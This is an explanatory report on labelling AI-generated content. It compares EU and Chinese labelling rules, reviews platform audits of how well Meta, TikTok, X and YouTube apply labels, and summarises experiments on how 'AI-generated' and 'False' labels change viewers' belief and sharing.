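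- **A research paper.** The authors use AI to restructure the introduction and tighten the prose. Restructuring goes beyond standard editing, so the AI system's output needs a machine-readable mark. But the authors check the paper and take responsibility for it, so readers should see no label.
- **A news article.** Journalists use AI to transcribe interviews, summarise documents and suggest headlines. Transcripts are exempt from marking, while summaries are not. The published article needs no label if an editor has properly checked it.
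- **A painting.** An artist paints over an AI-generated sketch. The file may still contain the generator's mark, but a work that doesn't look like a record of something real is not a deepfake, so it needs no visible label.

The objection is therefore stronger against the hidden marks than against the visible labels. It would also be strong against visible labels if platforms displayed an "AI-generated" label whenever their software found a mark. The Commission encourages platforms to use the marks to inform people about the origin of content, and a platform that did this automatically would label both the research paper and the painting. The distinctions in the rules for visible labels would then make little practical difference.

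It is less clear that the threshold is workable in close cases. The guidelines exempt "minor stylistic polishing" but not a change of style, and an editor who makes stiff prose lively could be doing either. Sekwenz lists beauty filters, extended backgrounds and AI captions as other hard cases, and argues that they need finer categories than "real" and "fake". The March 2026 draft of the Code moved towards finer categories with separate icons for "AI generated" and "AI modified" content.

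Even experienced researchers can disagree about whether a post is AI-made or a deepfake, as Rijsbosch and colleagues found when they classified posts themselves. Deployers should find this easier, because they at least know whether they used AI.

A rule that covered every use of AI would avoid most of these disputes. But it would also require labels on photographs that AI had only sharpened, and readers would learn little from a label they saw everywhere. To make labelling more selective, the EU had to add tests that depend on what the content means and how people will interpret it.

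### China's labelling measures

China's 2025 labelling measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Abbas and colleagues report that service providers must use visible labels, metadata or both. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has begun to enforce the measures. In April 2026 it named three platforms that had failed to comply (Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI), warned them and ordered them to fix the problem.

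A regulator can find that a label is missing without ruling on whether the content is true. Other Chinese laws require such rulings. Since 2015 it has been a crime to invent and spread false information about disasters, epidemics, emergencies or police matters if this seriously disrupts public order, and separate rules govern what AI systems may generate. If someone posts an AI-generated picture of a flood that never happened, a correct label would satisfy the labelling measures but would not be a defence against a charge of spreading false information.

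The EU has content rules alongside its labelling rules, including the ban on non-consensual intimate images. So even if a labelling law avoids judging whether content is true, the state may still do so under other laws.

### How common each approach is

Abbas and colleagues sorted the binding laws in their global survey into five overlapping groups.

| Approach | What the laws do | Approximate share |
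|---|---|---|
| **Criminal punishment** | Fine or imprison people who create or knowingly spread prohibited content | 45% |
| **Platform duties** | Require risk assessments, transparency or procedures for handling complaints | 35% |
| **Official rulings on truth** | Let a designated body decide whether a claim is true | 25% |
| **Remedies for victims** | Address intimate-image abuse, impersonation and harmful deepfakes | 6% |
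| **Provenance** | Require labels, watermarks or disclosure for AI content, or checks on users' identity | 4% |

The survey includes 271 binding instruments, so the provenance group contains only about 11, and some of these may concern identity checks rather than AI labels. But counting laws understates how many people labelling rules affect, because the survey leaves out state and provincial laws, including those of US states, and a count gives the AI Act, which applies in 27 countries, the same weight as a law that applies in one.

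Laws that let officials decide whether content is true are also more likely to expressly provide a way to challenge officials' decisions. Among the instruments the researchers could code for both features, 70% of those with this power expressly provided for an appeal or judicial review, compared with 40% of those without it. An express right of appeal may offer little protection if the courts are not independent, and general law may allow a challenge even where the instrument doesn't provide for one.

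Labelling is growing from a low base. Deepfakes or other synthetic content appear in 17 instruments adopted between 2023 and 2025, 9% of the total for those years, and hardly appear before 2020. Pending bills also emphasise labels and verifying where content came from more than new crimes of spreading false information. Governments have mostly added the newer rules to their existing laws, so officials who can now require labels can often still punish falsehoods.

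## Which approach can keep up with the volume of content on platforms?

A law can require labels, but people or software have to apply them to an enormous number of posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses both notices that content was made with AI and warnings that content may deceive. Software can attach the notices, but the warnings require a member of Meta's staff.

### Meta's change of policy in 2024

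In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter. Someone had looped the footage so that Biden seemed to touch her chest inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. At the time, Meta prohibited manipulated video only if AI had made or altered it and it showed people saying words they had not said. The clip met neither condition, so Meta left it up.

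The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, agreed in February 2024 that the clip broke no rule. But it called the rule on manipulated media incoherent and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created". It wanted Meta to define the harms it was trying to prevent and to cover media altered by any method. It also wanted Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and instead label it as significantly altered and potentially misleading.

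Meta moved from removal to labels, but the "Made with AI" label it introduced in May 2024 was mainly about origin. Meta applied it when software found a standard AI signal in an image or when the uploader disclosed AI use. *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) describes the backlash from people who had used AI only for small edits, such as extending a background. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted, explains that the company changed the wording to "AI info" to cover both content that AI had made and content it had only edited. The new wording is accurate more often, but viewers can't tell from it which kind of content they are seeing.

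Meta also suggested that it would consider the amount of AI editing. Leibowicz doubts that this is a good test, because a deepfake that changed just one word of a president's speech to an obscenity could still badly misrepresent the president.

Platforms have put origin labels on billions of items. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that users saw the "AI info" label on over 360 million items on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram during 29 days of October 2024. TikTok (2025) reported 1.3 billion labelled videos by November 2025, and C2PA put TikTok's total at more than 3 billion by July 2026, an average increase of about 7 million a day.

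Meta's other two labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", are closer to what the Board asked for. They are for realistic altered media that creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply them, after a person has reviewed the post.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, one post got past all of these labels and the fact-checkers too. A Facebook page that posed as a news source published an AI-made video of ruined buildings, with text claiming it showed Haifa live. The video received more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

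- **The origin label.** Meta could then apply "AI info" automatically only to still images, as the Oversight Board explains in its full decision. For video it relied on the uploader, who in this case was pretending to be a journalist.
- **The risk label.** Six users reported the post, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. By the time the policy teams looked, after the Board had taken the case, they thought that a label was no longer relevant.
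- **The fact-check.** Meta's software put the video in the fact-checkers' queue on the day it appeared. They never reached it, because Meta flags more posts than they can review.

The Board told Meta in March 2026 to invest in better detection of AI video and audio, and to let automated systems send many more posts to the people who can apply the risk labels.

### What the September 2026 audit found

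A platform's own total shows how many posts it labelled, but not how many it should have labelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues, at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, tried to measure both. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 15 keywords related to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five related to AI. After removing duplicates and unusable posts, they had 10,722. They coded a random sample of 500 by hand, with 125 from each platform and four fifths from the risk keywords.

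The researchers identified 75 deepfakes in the sample, based on their interpretation of EU guidance. Of the 43 found through risk keywords, only 14 (33%) carried a platform AI label. This count seems to include labels added by creators, since the researchers could not tell who had applied a label on X or YouTube. Deepfakes found through AI keywords were labelled more often, perhaps because people who mention AI in a caption are also more willing to disclose it.

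The deepfakes in the sample that had a view count received a median of 160,000 views and a mean of 8 million, so a few reached far larger audiences than the rest. These figures include both labelled and unlabelled deepfakes.

The researchers also uploaded the 17 files described earlier, made with ten popular AI tools, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

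| Platform | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible without opening the description | Posts from risk keywords with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instagram** | 14 of 17 | 60% | 19% |
| **TikTok** | 10 of 17 | 100% | 11% |
| **X** | 7 of 17 | 100% | 1% |
| **YouTube** | 5 of 8 | 82% | 5% |

The last column shows that labels are now common on Instagram and TikTok, even among posts about wars and elections. It is not a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the posts in the table are AI-generated.

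Missing marks explain only some of the failures in the upload test. Seven of the uploads came from Luma, whose files carried no machine-readable signal. The platforms labelled only 34 of the other 52 uploads, or 65%. TikTok says it reads Content Credentials, yet it labelled neither file from OpenAI, whose output carries them. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini.

Platforms also make labelling harder for one another. They strip most provenance signals from uploaded files, and only TikTok consistently added its own to labelled files. If someone saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may have much less evidence of how it was made than the first did.

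The audit has several limits. Even if the 43 deepfakes were a simple random sample, the true labelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Because the researchers searched by keyword, the sample doesn't represent what people generally see on these platforms. The upload test used one account on one day. The results also don't reflect a platform's quick removal of its worst deepfakes, because those posts were gone before the researchers searched.

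The coders may also have missed the most convincing deepfakes, since they required clear signs of manipulation. Five posts they had coded as unclear or as showing no such signs carried an AI label. Finally, the audit took place before the EU's grace period for older AI systems ended, so its results don't show how well labelling works now that the marking duty applies to those systems.

### Are platforms getting better at labelling?

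Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested platforms' labelling in autumn 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool.

In a second test, from March 2026, Indicator used more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Results depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used for the upload. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

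Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in the March test. Six months later, it labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with tools from the same three companies. Five files are too few to give a reliable rate, but the increase is too large to attribute to chance. YouTube did worse than before on one file, the OpenAI video, which it failed to label.

Studies of posts already on the platforms are harder to compare, because each defines a label differently. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), from AI Forensics, a European organisation that audits platforms, examined top search results for 13 hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and about half of those disclosed it. On Instagram, 23% of the results with AI imagery disclosed it, but there were only 13 such posts. The study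 counted a hashtag in the caption as disclosure, while Rijsbosch and colleagues did not.

The larger change is in who applies the labels. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that used automation to produce AI content in bulk. In one month they published over 43,000 posts, which received 4.5 billion views. About 55% of the AI content had no label, and TikTok had labelled less than 1.38%. In the September 2026 audit, by contrast, creators had added only 37% of the AI labels on TikTok. The two samples differ greatly, but a system that relies less on uploaders being honest has a better chance of coping with accounts like these.

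### How much do fact-checkers and Community Notes cover?

The fact-checking organisations in EDMO's European network published 1,605 articles in December 2025, or about 52 a day. At around the same time, TikTok was labelling millions of videos a day. Comparing these counts overstates TikTok's advantage, because many of the labelled videos were harmless and a single fact-check can address a claim that thousands of people have repeated.

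Meta takes advantage of this repetition with matching software. Once a fact-checker rates a video, Meta applies the rating to identical and nearly identical copies. If the rating concerns a video and its caption together, both have to match. Meta keeps the match narrow because a small change in wording can make a false claim true.

The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* describes a case in which Meta's software matched content too narrowly. After the arrest of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, someone took footage of a protest in Serbia, added chants of "Duterte", and presented it as a rally in the Netherlands. Fact-checkers rated several versions false. The version in this case had a different song in the background, so the software did not copy the rating to it, and the fact-checkers never reached it in their queue. It received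 about 100,000 views. Fact-checkers were covering the subject, and Agence France-Presse had by then checked more than 30 claims about the arrest.

Meta temporarily showed the post to fewer people outside the United States because its software predicted that the post contained misinformation. This response was fast, but no person had confirmed the prediction. The Board suggested giving fact-checkers a separate queue for posts that resemble ones they have already rated, and Meta said it was already doing this.

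An origin label can save fact-checkers some work. Under Meta's rules, they cannot rate a post just for being inauthentic if it has one of Meta's AI labels, but they can still rate it for a separate false claim. Viewers could have learned from a correct label that AI made the Haifa video, but a fact-checker would still have had to check a claim about casualties in its caption.

Community Notes has far more contributors than fact-checking organisations have staff, but most of the contributors' notes are never published. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* counts nearly 2.2 million proposed notes on X, of which 10.9% are visible. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA, 2025) found that the share of English notes published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes published rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

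From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of the notes that AI accounts wrote and 8.9% of those that people wrote, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Li and Bakker's experiment found the opposite, but it compared notes on the same posts, whereas the think tank compared notes across all posts. AI accounts may have worked on posts that were more likely to get a note. The think tank's totals imply that X displayed about 190 notes a day.

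A low publication rate is only partly a failure, because some notes are wrong or unnecessary, and several people may propose notes on one post when only one is needed. The more serious problem is that many notes are never properly considered. DDIA found 77,108 English notes, or 17%, that nobody had rated by early 2025, and the backlog seemed to be growing.

Notes that did appear took 14 days on average in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. A typical note may be quicker, since a few very late ones can raise the average, but two weeks is too long for a rumour that spreads in an afternoon. According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), criticism of these delays led X to test a new scoring method in November 2025. Meta and TikTok have not published their note algorithms or contributors' ratings, so outsiders can't check the speed of their systems in the same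 way.

### What happens to small error rates at this volume?

An AI detector can process posts that carry no mark, but at this scale even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose that a platform receives 10 million posts a day and AI made 5% of them. Its detector finds 90% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

- **AI posts:** 500,000, of which the detector flags 450,000 and misses 50,000.
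- **Other posts:** 9,500,000, of which it wrongly flags 95,000.

The detector flags 545,000 posts a day, and about one in six of those flags is wrong. That proportion depends heavily on how common AI posts are and on the false-alarm rate.

| AI share of posts | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 450,000 | 95,000 | 17% |
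| 5% | 0.1% | 450,000 | 9,500 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 45,000 | 99,500 | 69% |

The bottom row is relevant to using a detector on news photographs, where AI images may be rare. A detector that is right five times in six across the whole platform would be right less than one time in three there.

Suppose the platform employs 1,000 fact-checkers who can each check five posts a day. Together they can check 5,000 posts, or 0.05% of the day's total. At that pace, they would need 109 days to review one day's flags from the detector, even if they did nothing else.

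The platform could avoid most false alarms by relying on watermarks and signed records, because a photograph that never went through an AI tool will rarely carry a valid AI mark. But it would miss more AI posts. At the 61% rate from the September upload test, it would label 305,000 of the 500,000 AI posts and miss 195,000, even if nobody removed a mark on purpose. It would also face the complaint about "Made with AI" again, since a photograph with a trivial edit can carry a valid mark.

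YouTube combines the two methods. It introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in labels on videos uploaded from July onwards. Creators can remove a label based on this system, but not one based on more reliable signals. This lets honest creators quickly remove a mistaken label, but it also lets dishonest creators remove a correct one.

### Can AI check truth at the same scale?

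Grok's quick replies on X suggest that software can judge claims about as fast as people ask about them. An AI system that checked all 10 million posts in the example would remove the limit of 5,000 a day. If 2% of the posts contain a false claim and the system has the same error rates as the detector, it would correctly flag 180,000 posts and wrongly flag 98,000, so 35% of its flags would be mistaken.

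Those error rates are also much harder to measure for systems that judge truth than for systems that detect origin. The developer of an AI detector can generate a million images, mix them with a million photographs from known cameras, and count the mistakes. To test a truth-checking system on new claims, someone first has to decide which claims are true. Professional fact-checkers often disagree, so a system's measured accuracy would depend partly on whose verdicts the developer used. Automation should help most with the many claims that are easy to settle, such as the date of an election.

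*Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* shows that AI wrote 53.6% of the Community Notes rated helpful over one week in May 2026. But people still have to rate the notes, and the R Street Institute found that most notes, whether written by AI or by people, never receive enough ratings. Writing notes faster doesn't help much when there are too few raters. X could let AI rate the notes as well, which would clear the backlog in hours, but the judgement would then belong to whoever trained the rating model and set the confidence threshold for showing a note.

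A platform could instead use software to decide which posts fact-checkers review first. If one in 100 of the detector's 545,000 flagged posts drew a large audience, that would leave 5,450 a day, slightly more than the team of 1,000 fact-checkers could handle. They would catch a post like the Haifa video this way, but would still miss genuine old photographs with false captions.

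## What do readers conclude from each kind of label?

A "False" label gives viewers a verdict on a claim, whereas with an "AI-generated" label they have to judge the claim themselves. In most experiments, people treat the "AI-generated" label as a reason for mild doubt. Whether that doubt is a mistake depends on how often AI content is false.

### How much should an AI label change belief?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feed has 1,000 posts and 100 of them are false. AI made 40 of the false posts and 180 of the 900 true ones. If the platform labels every AI post and nothing else, 220 posts carry the label, and 40 of those (18%) are false.

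The label should therefore raise a viewer's estimate that a post is false from 10% to 18%. A viewer who took it to mean "false" would be wrong about more than four labelled posts in five. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of falsehood with the label = odds without it × (AI share of false posts / AI share of true posts)

Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 40/20, so the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 18%, as before. How far the odds move depends on the ratio, which changes as harmless uses of AI become more common.

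| AI share of false posts | AI share of true posts | Chance that a labelled post is false |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 31% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 7% |

In the third row the label says nothing about truth, and in the last row it is a small reason to trust the post.

A missing label is weak evidence that a post is true. With perfect labelling in the original example, 60 of the 780 unlabelled posts are false, or just under 8%. If the platform labels only half of the AI posts, 80 of the 890 unlabelled posts are false, or 9%. Viewers should trust those posts only slightly more than they would in a feed with no labels.

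Even a viewer who reasons perfectly will lose some confidence in the 180 true AI posts, because a provenance label doesn't distinguish them from the 40 false ones. Provenance labels therefore inevitably reduce belief in some accurate content. A fact-check label avoids most of this loss if the fact-checkers are usually right, and it justifies a much larger drop in belief in the posts it marks.

### Labels on misleading AI images

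Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of label. They ran one experiment in October 2023 with 3,223 Americans and another that December with 4,356. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

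| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"AI-generated"** | First | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| **"Manipulated"** | First | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| **"False"** | First | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| **Hybrid: AI-generated and could mislead** | Second | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |
| **Hybrid: digitally altered and could mislead** | Second | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |

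A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 SD means the average person who saw the label was more doubtful than about 56% of those who saw no label. For a drop of 0.34 SD, the figure is about 63%. A label with no effect would give 50%, so all these effects are fairly small.

"Manipulated" lowered belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did, but the gap between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a mention of AI lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations on average, and the words "could mislead people" lowered it by 0.14. Wittenberg and colleagues found no sign that either one made the other more effective.

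The "AI-generated" label alone barely changed intended sharing. The estimates were −0.04 SD in the first experiment and −0.07 SD in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment reduced intended sharing. People may share a post they doubt because it is funny or concerns something they care about. The "AI-generated" label therefore suits a platform that wants to inform viewers without affecting a post's reach, but not one that wants to slow a hoax.

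In the second experiment, participants also rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than "Misleading" for working out whether the content was true, although only the "Misleading" label is about truth.

Every image in both experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief made participants more accurate, and the study can't show what the same labels do to belief in accurate content. The data are also three years old, from a time when many Americans had little experience of generative AI. The study measured intentions to share rather than actual sharing, and some participants admitted that they had not noticed the banner at first.

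### Labels on accurate content

An earlier experiment, reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), did include true claims. In late summer 2023, Altay and Gilardi asked 1,976 Americans to rate 16 news headlines for accuracy or say whether they would share them. Half the headlines were true. ChatGPT had written half of the true ones and half of the false ones, and people had written the rest.

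An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label on false headlines lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and on headlines written by people that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Since AI was equally common among the true and false headlines, the label carried no information about truth in this experiment, as in the third row of the earlier table. Ideally, it would not have changed the ratings. But participants couldn't know that, and may have relied on what they had heard about AI elsewhere.

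A second study, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain in March 2024, examined why they reacted this way. The label had no significant effect on participants who read that "AI-generated" meant AI had polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Others read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and they rated the headlines lower by about as much as people given no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless told otherwise. Meta's "AI info" label could lead readers to the same assumption, because it covers both small edits and complete fabrications.

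A more specific label might correct it. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found more detailed labels on AI images more transparent, but the extra detail did not change how much they engaged with the images. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Most of these experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may not react as the wider public does. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. All participants read a BBC-style web article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. For about half, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

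The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It slightly reduced interest in the policy but did not significantly change support for it or concern about misinformation in general. The fall in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. This suggests that the effect could shrink as people become more familiar with AI, though Wang and colleagues did not follow anyone over time.

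Studies of images have also found that labels reduce belief in true claims. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 participants news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Labels on the AI-made images reduced belief in both the true and the false claims that accompanied them. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments, with 11,044 participants, in which labels on political news posts lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

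In one experiment, an AI label made true posts less credible and false posts more credible, according to *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about the study. Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang had GPT-4 write accurate and misleading posts about food safety and disease in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that 433 participants each rated eight of these posts. One possible explanation is that people who saw the label paid less attention to the wording, which would move both ratings towards the middle. No other experiment described here found that an AI label made a false post more believable, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

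Readers can also penalize whoever used the AI. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen of New York University said his team's tests of disclosures on political advertisements showed that labels hurt candidates who used generative AI.

### Why do some studies find no effect?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments instead of news. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

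The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label did not significantly affect this increase, ratings of accuracy or intended sharing. Compared with no label, the estimated difference in support was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have reduced the messages' effect, but probably by less than a fifth. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

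Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong's *It Works When It Works* (2025) reports another null result, for labels on political images. The labels convinced people that humans had contributed less to an image, whether or not AI had made it. But they did not change how truthful people thought the images were, or whether people intended to engage with them.

| Study | What carried the AI label | What participants judged | Effect of the label |
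|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI images | Whether the claim was true | Less belief |
| Altay and Gilardi | True and false headlines | Accuracy | Slightly lower |
| Wang and colleagues | A policy article | Accuracy | Slightly lower |
| Wang and colleagues | The same article | Support for the policy | None detected |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | Accuracy and support for the policy | None detected |
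| Sanderson and colleagues | Political images | Truthfulness | None detected |

The difference depends partly on the kind of content being labelled. A photograph of a collapsed bridge is evidence that the bridge collapsed, and an AI label takes that evidence away. But readers can assess the reasons in an argument for paying student athletes, whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, evidence-based messages may be especially little affected by information about who wrote them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, describes studies in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for some of the loss.

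The measured effect of a label also depends on what readers are asked. In Wang and colleagues' study, the same people thought the labelled article less accurate but supported the policy just as much. Opinions about a policy also rest on values and experience, so a small doubt about one article may not change them.

The wording and the comparison group also differ. Gallegos and colleagues credited an "expert" AI model, which may have offset some distrust. Of the people who saw no author, 31% already thought that AI had written the message, so a label would have given them no new information. People's expectations about the surrounding content can matter too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of Airbnb profiles in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people thought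 they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles.

None of this fully explains the null result for political images, because other experiments found that labels lowered belief in such images. Perhaps people judged the images by what they already thought of the politicians, so the label had little effect.

### Do people trust unlabelled content more?

When a platform labels some false headlines as false, people tend to believe the unlabelled ones more, as if someone had checked them. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. The equivalent for AI labels is the *implied authenticity effect*, in which labelling some content makes viewers more confident that unlabelled content is genuine.

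Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect of this kind on headlines. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for it in images. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with authentic news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The label read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. The smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so it was a hybrid label. Participants judged whether the event in each image had really happened.

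Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them, by 0.27 and 0.28 SD. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 SD (confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled images. In Pennycook's experiments with fact-check labels, the ratio was about a third.

A small rise in confidence in the unlabelled images was reasonable, because only three of the nine were fake, compared with half of all the images. The rise was statistically significant for the authentic photographs but not for the unlabelled AI images, though the study was too small to establish that the effect differed between them. If it did, people mostly became more confident about the authentic photographs.

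*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no overall effect. They think labels on some AI images implied that later unlabelled ones were authentic, but also made people more suspicious of images in general, and that these two reactions cancelled out.

Partial labelling does more good than harm if it lowers belief in AI images overall, which a rough estimate from Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures suggests happens once a platform labels more than about 17% of them. On their scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.091, and the presence of labels raised belief in an unlabelled image by 0.019. The estimate assumes that both effects apply equally to all AI images. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on a third of the deepfakes in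 their searches for risk-related keywords, above that level.

The result looks worse when the estimate includes false posts that don't involve AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made participants more susceptible to false claims with human-made images, such as an old photograph with a new caption. About 15% of recent fact-checks in EDMO's network concerned AI content. If a platform had 100 false posts with that mix and labelled all 15 of the AI posts, total belief would fall by 15 × 0.091 ≈ 1.4 for those posts and rise by 85 × 0.019 ≈ 1.6 for the other 85, so the two effects would roughly cancel.

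This calculation is only an illustration. The estimate of the rise is so imprecise that the net effect could be in either direction, and it comes from a feed in which a quarter of the posts carried labels. Fewer labels may have less effect on belief in the posts around them. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of greater trust in accurate, unlabelled posts, which are far more common than false ones. But it shows that a small change in belief can matter if it affects most of the feed.

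### A warning does not erase a video

A viewer may accept that a video is fake and still be influenced by it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a video in which a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake.

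The table shows how many participants thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video and warning | Bribe (second experiment) | Eating meat (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| **Deepfake, no warning** | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| **Deepfake, specific warning** | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| **Real video, no warning** | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| **Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake** | 65.8% | 78.9% |

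The warning had a substantial effect, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the fake confession. When a noisy slot machine drowned out the incriminating words, only 10.4% concluded from the video that the official was guilty. In the first experiment, 53.8% of those who received the warning and accepted that the video was fake still used its content to conclude that Carter was guilty, so disbelief in the warning could explain only part of the video's remaining influence.

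A general reminder that deepfakes exist did not make people more likely to think that the video was fake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt, even when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such reminders because the reminders may spread distrust of all video.

The fictional setting makes these results harder to apply to news. Participants knew nothing about Carter except what the experiment told them, and some may have treated the confession as part of a story whose facts they were supposed to accept. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Each group in the second experiment with a warning also had only 34 to 40 people, so the percentages are imprecise.

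Giving people more reasons to doubt a deepfake may not make a warning about it more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested this with a fake video in which a witness accuses someone of a crime. Attacks on the witness's credibility did not increase the warning's effect.

### Fact-check labels and Community Notes

The evidence for fact-check labels is older and more consistent. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier research that labels on content that fact-checkers have rated false generally reduce belief and sharing, even among people inclined to see the labels as biased. Altay and Gilardi also found reductions in their experiment, where the "False" label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.58 points and intended sharing by 0.52 on a six-point scale. When every AI headline carried an AI label, the label's effect on sharing was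 0.12 points, which could have been chance.

Fact-check labels have side effects too, including the implied truth effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which measures against misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information. A "False" label on an accurate story is likely to do more damage than a mistaken AI label, because people give "False" labels more weight.

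It is less clear whether people care who issues the correction. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 Dutch participants false AI images about climate change or immigration. The correction came from an AI system, from fact-checkers or from other users through a community note. The three were about equally effective overall, but community notes worked best for images about immigration, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. All three stated both that AI had made the image and that the post was misleading, so the experiment doesn't show that a plain AI label works as well as a fact-check.

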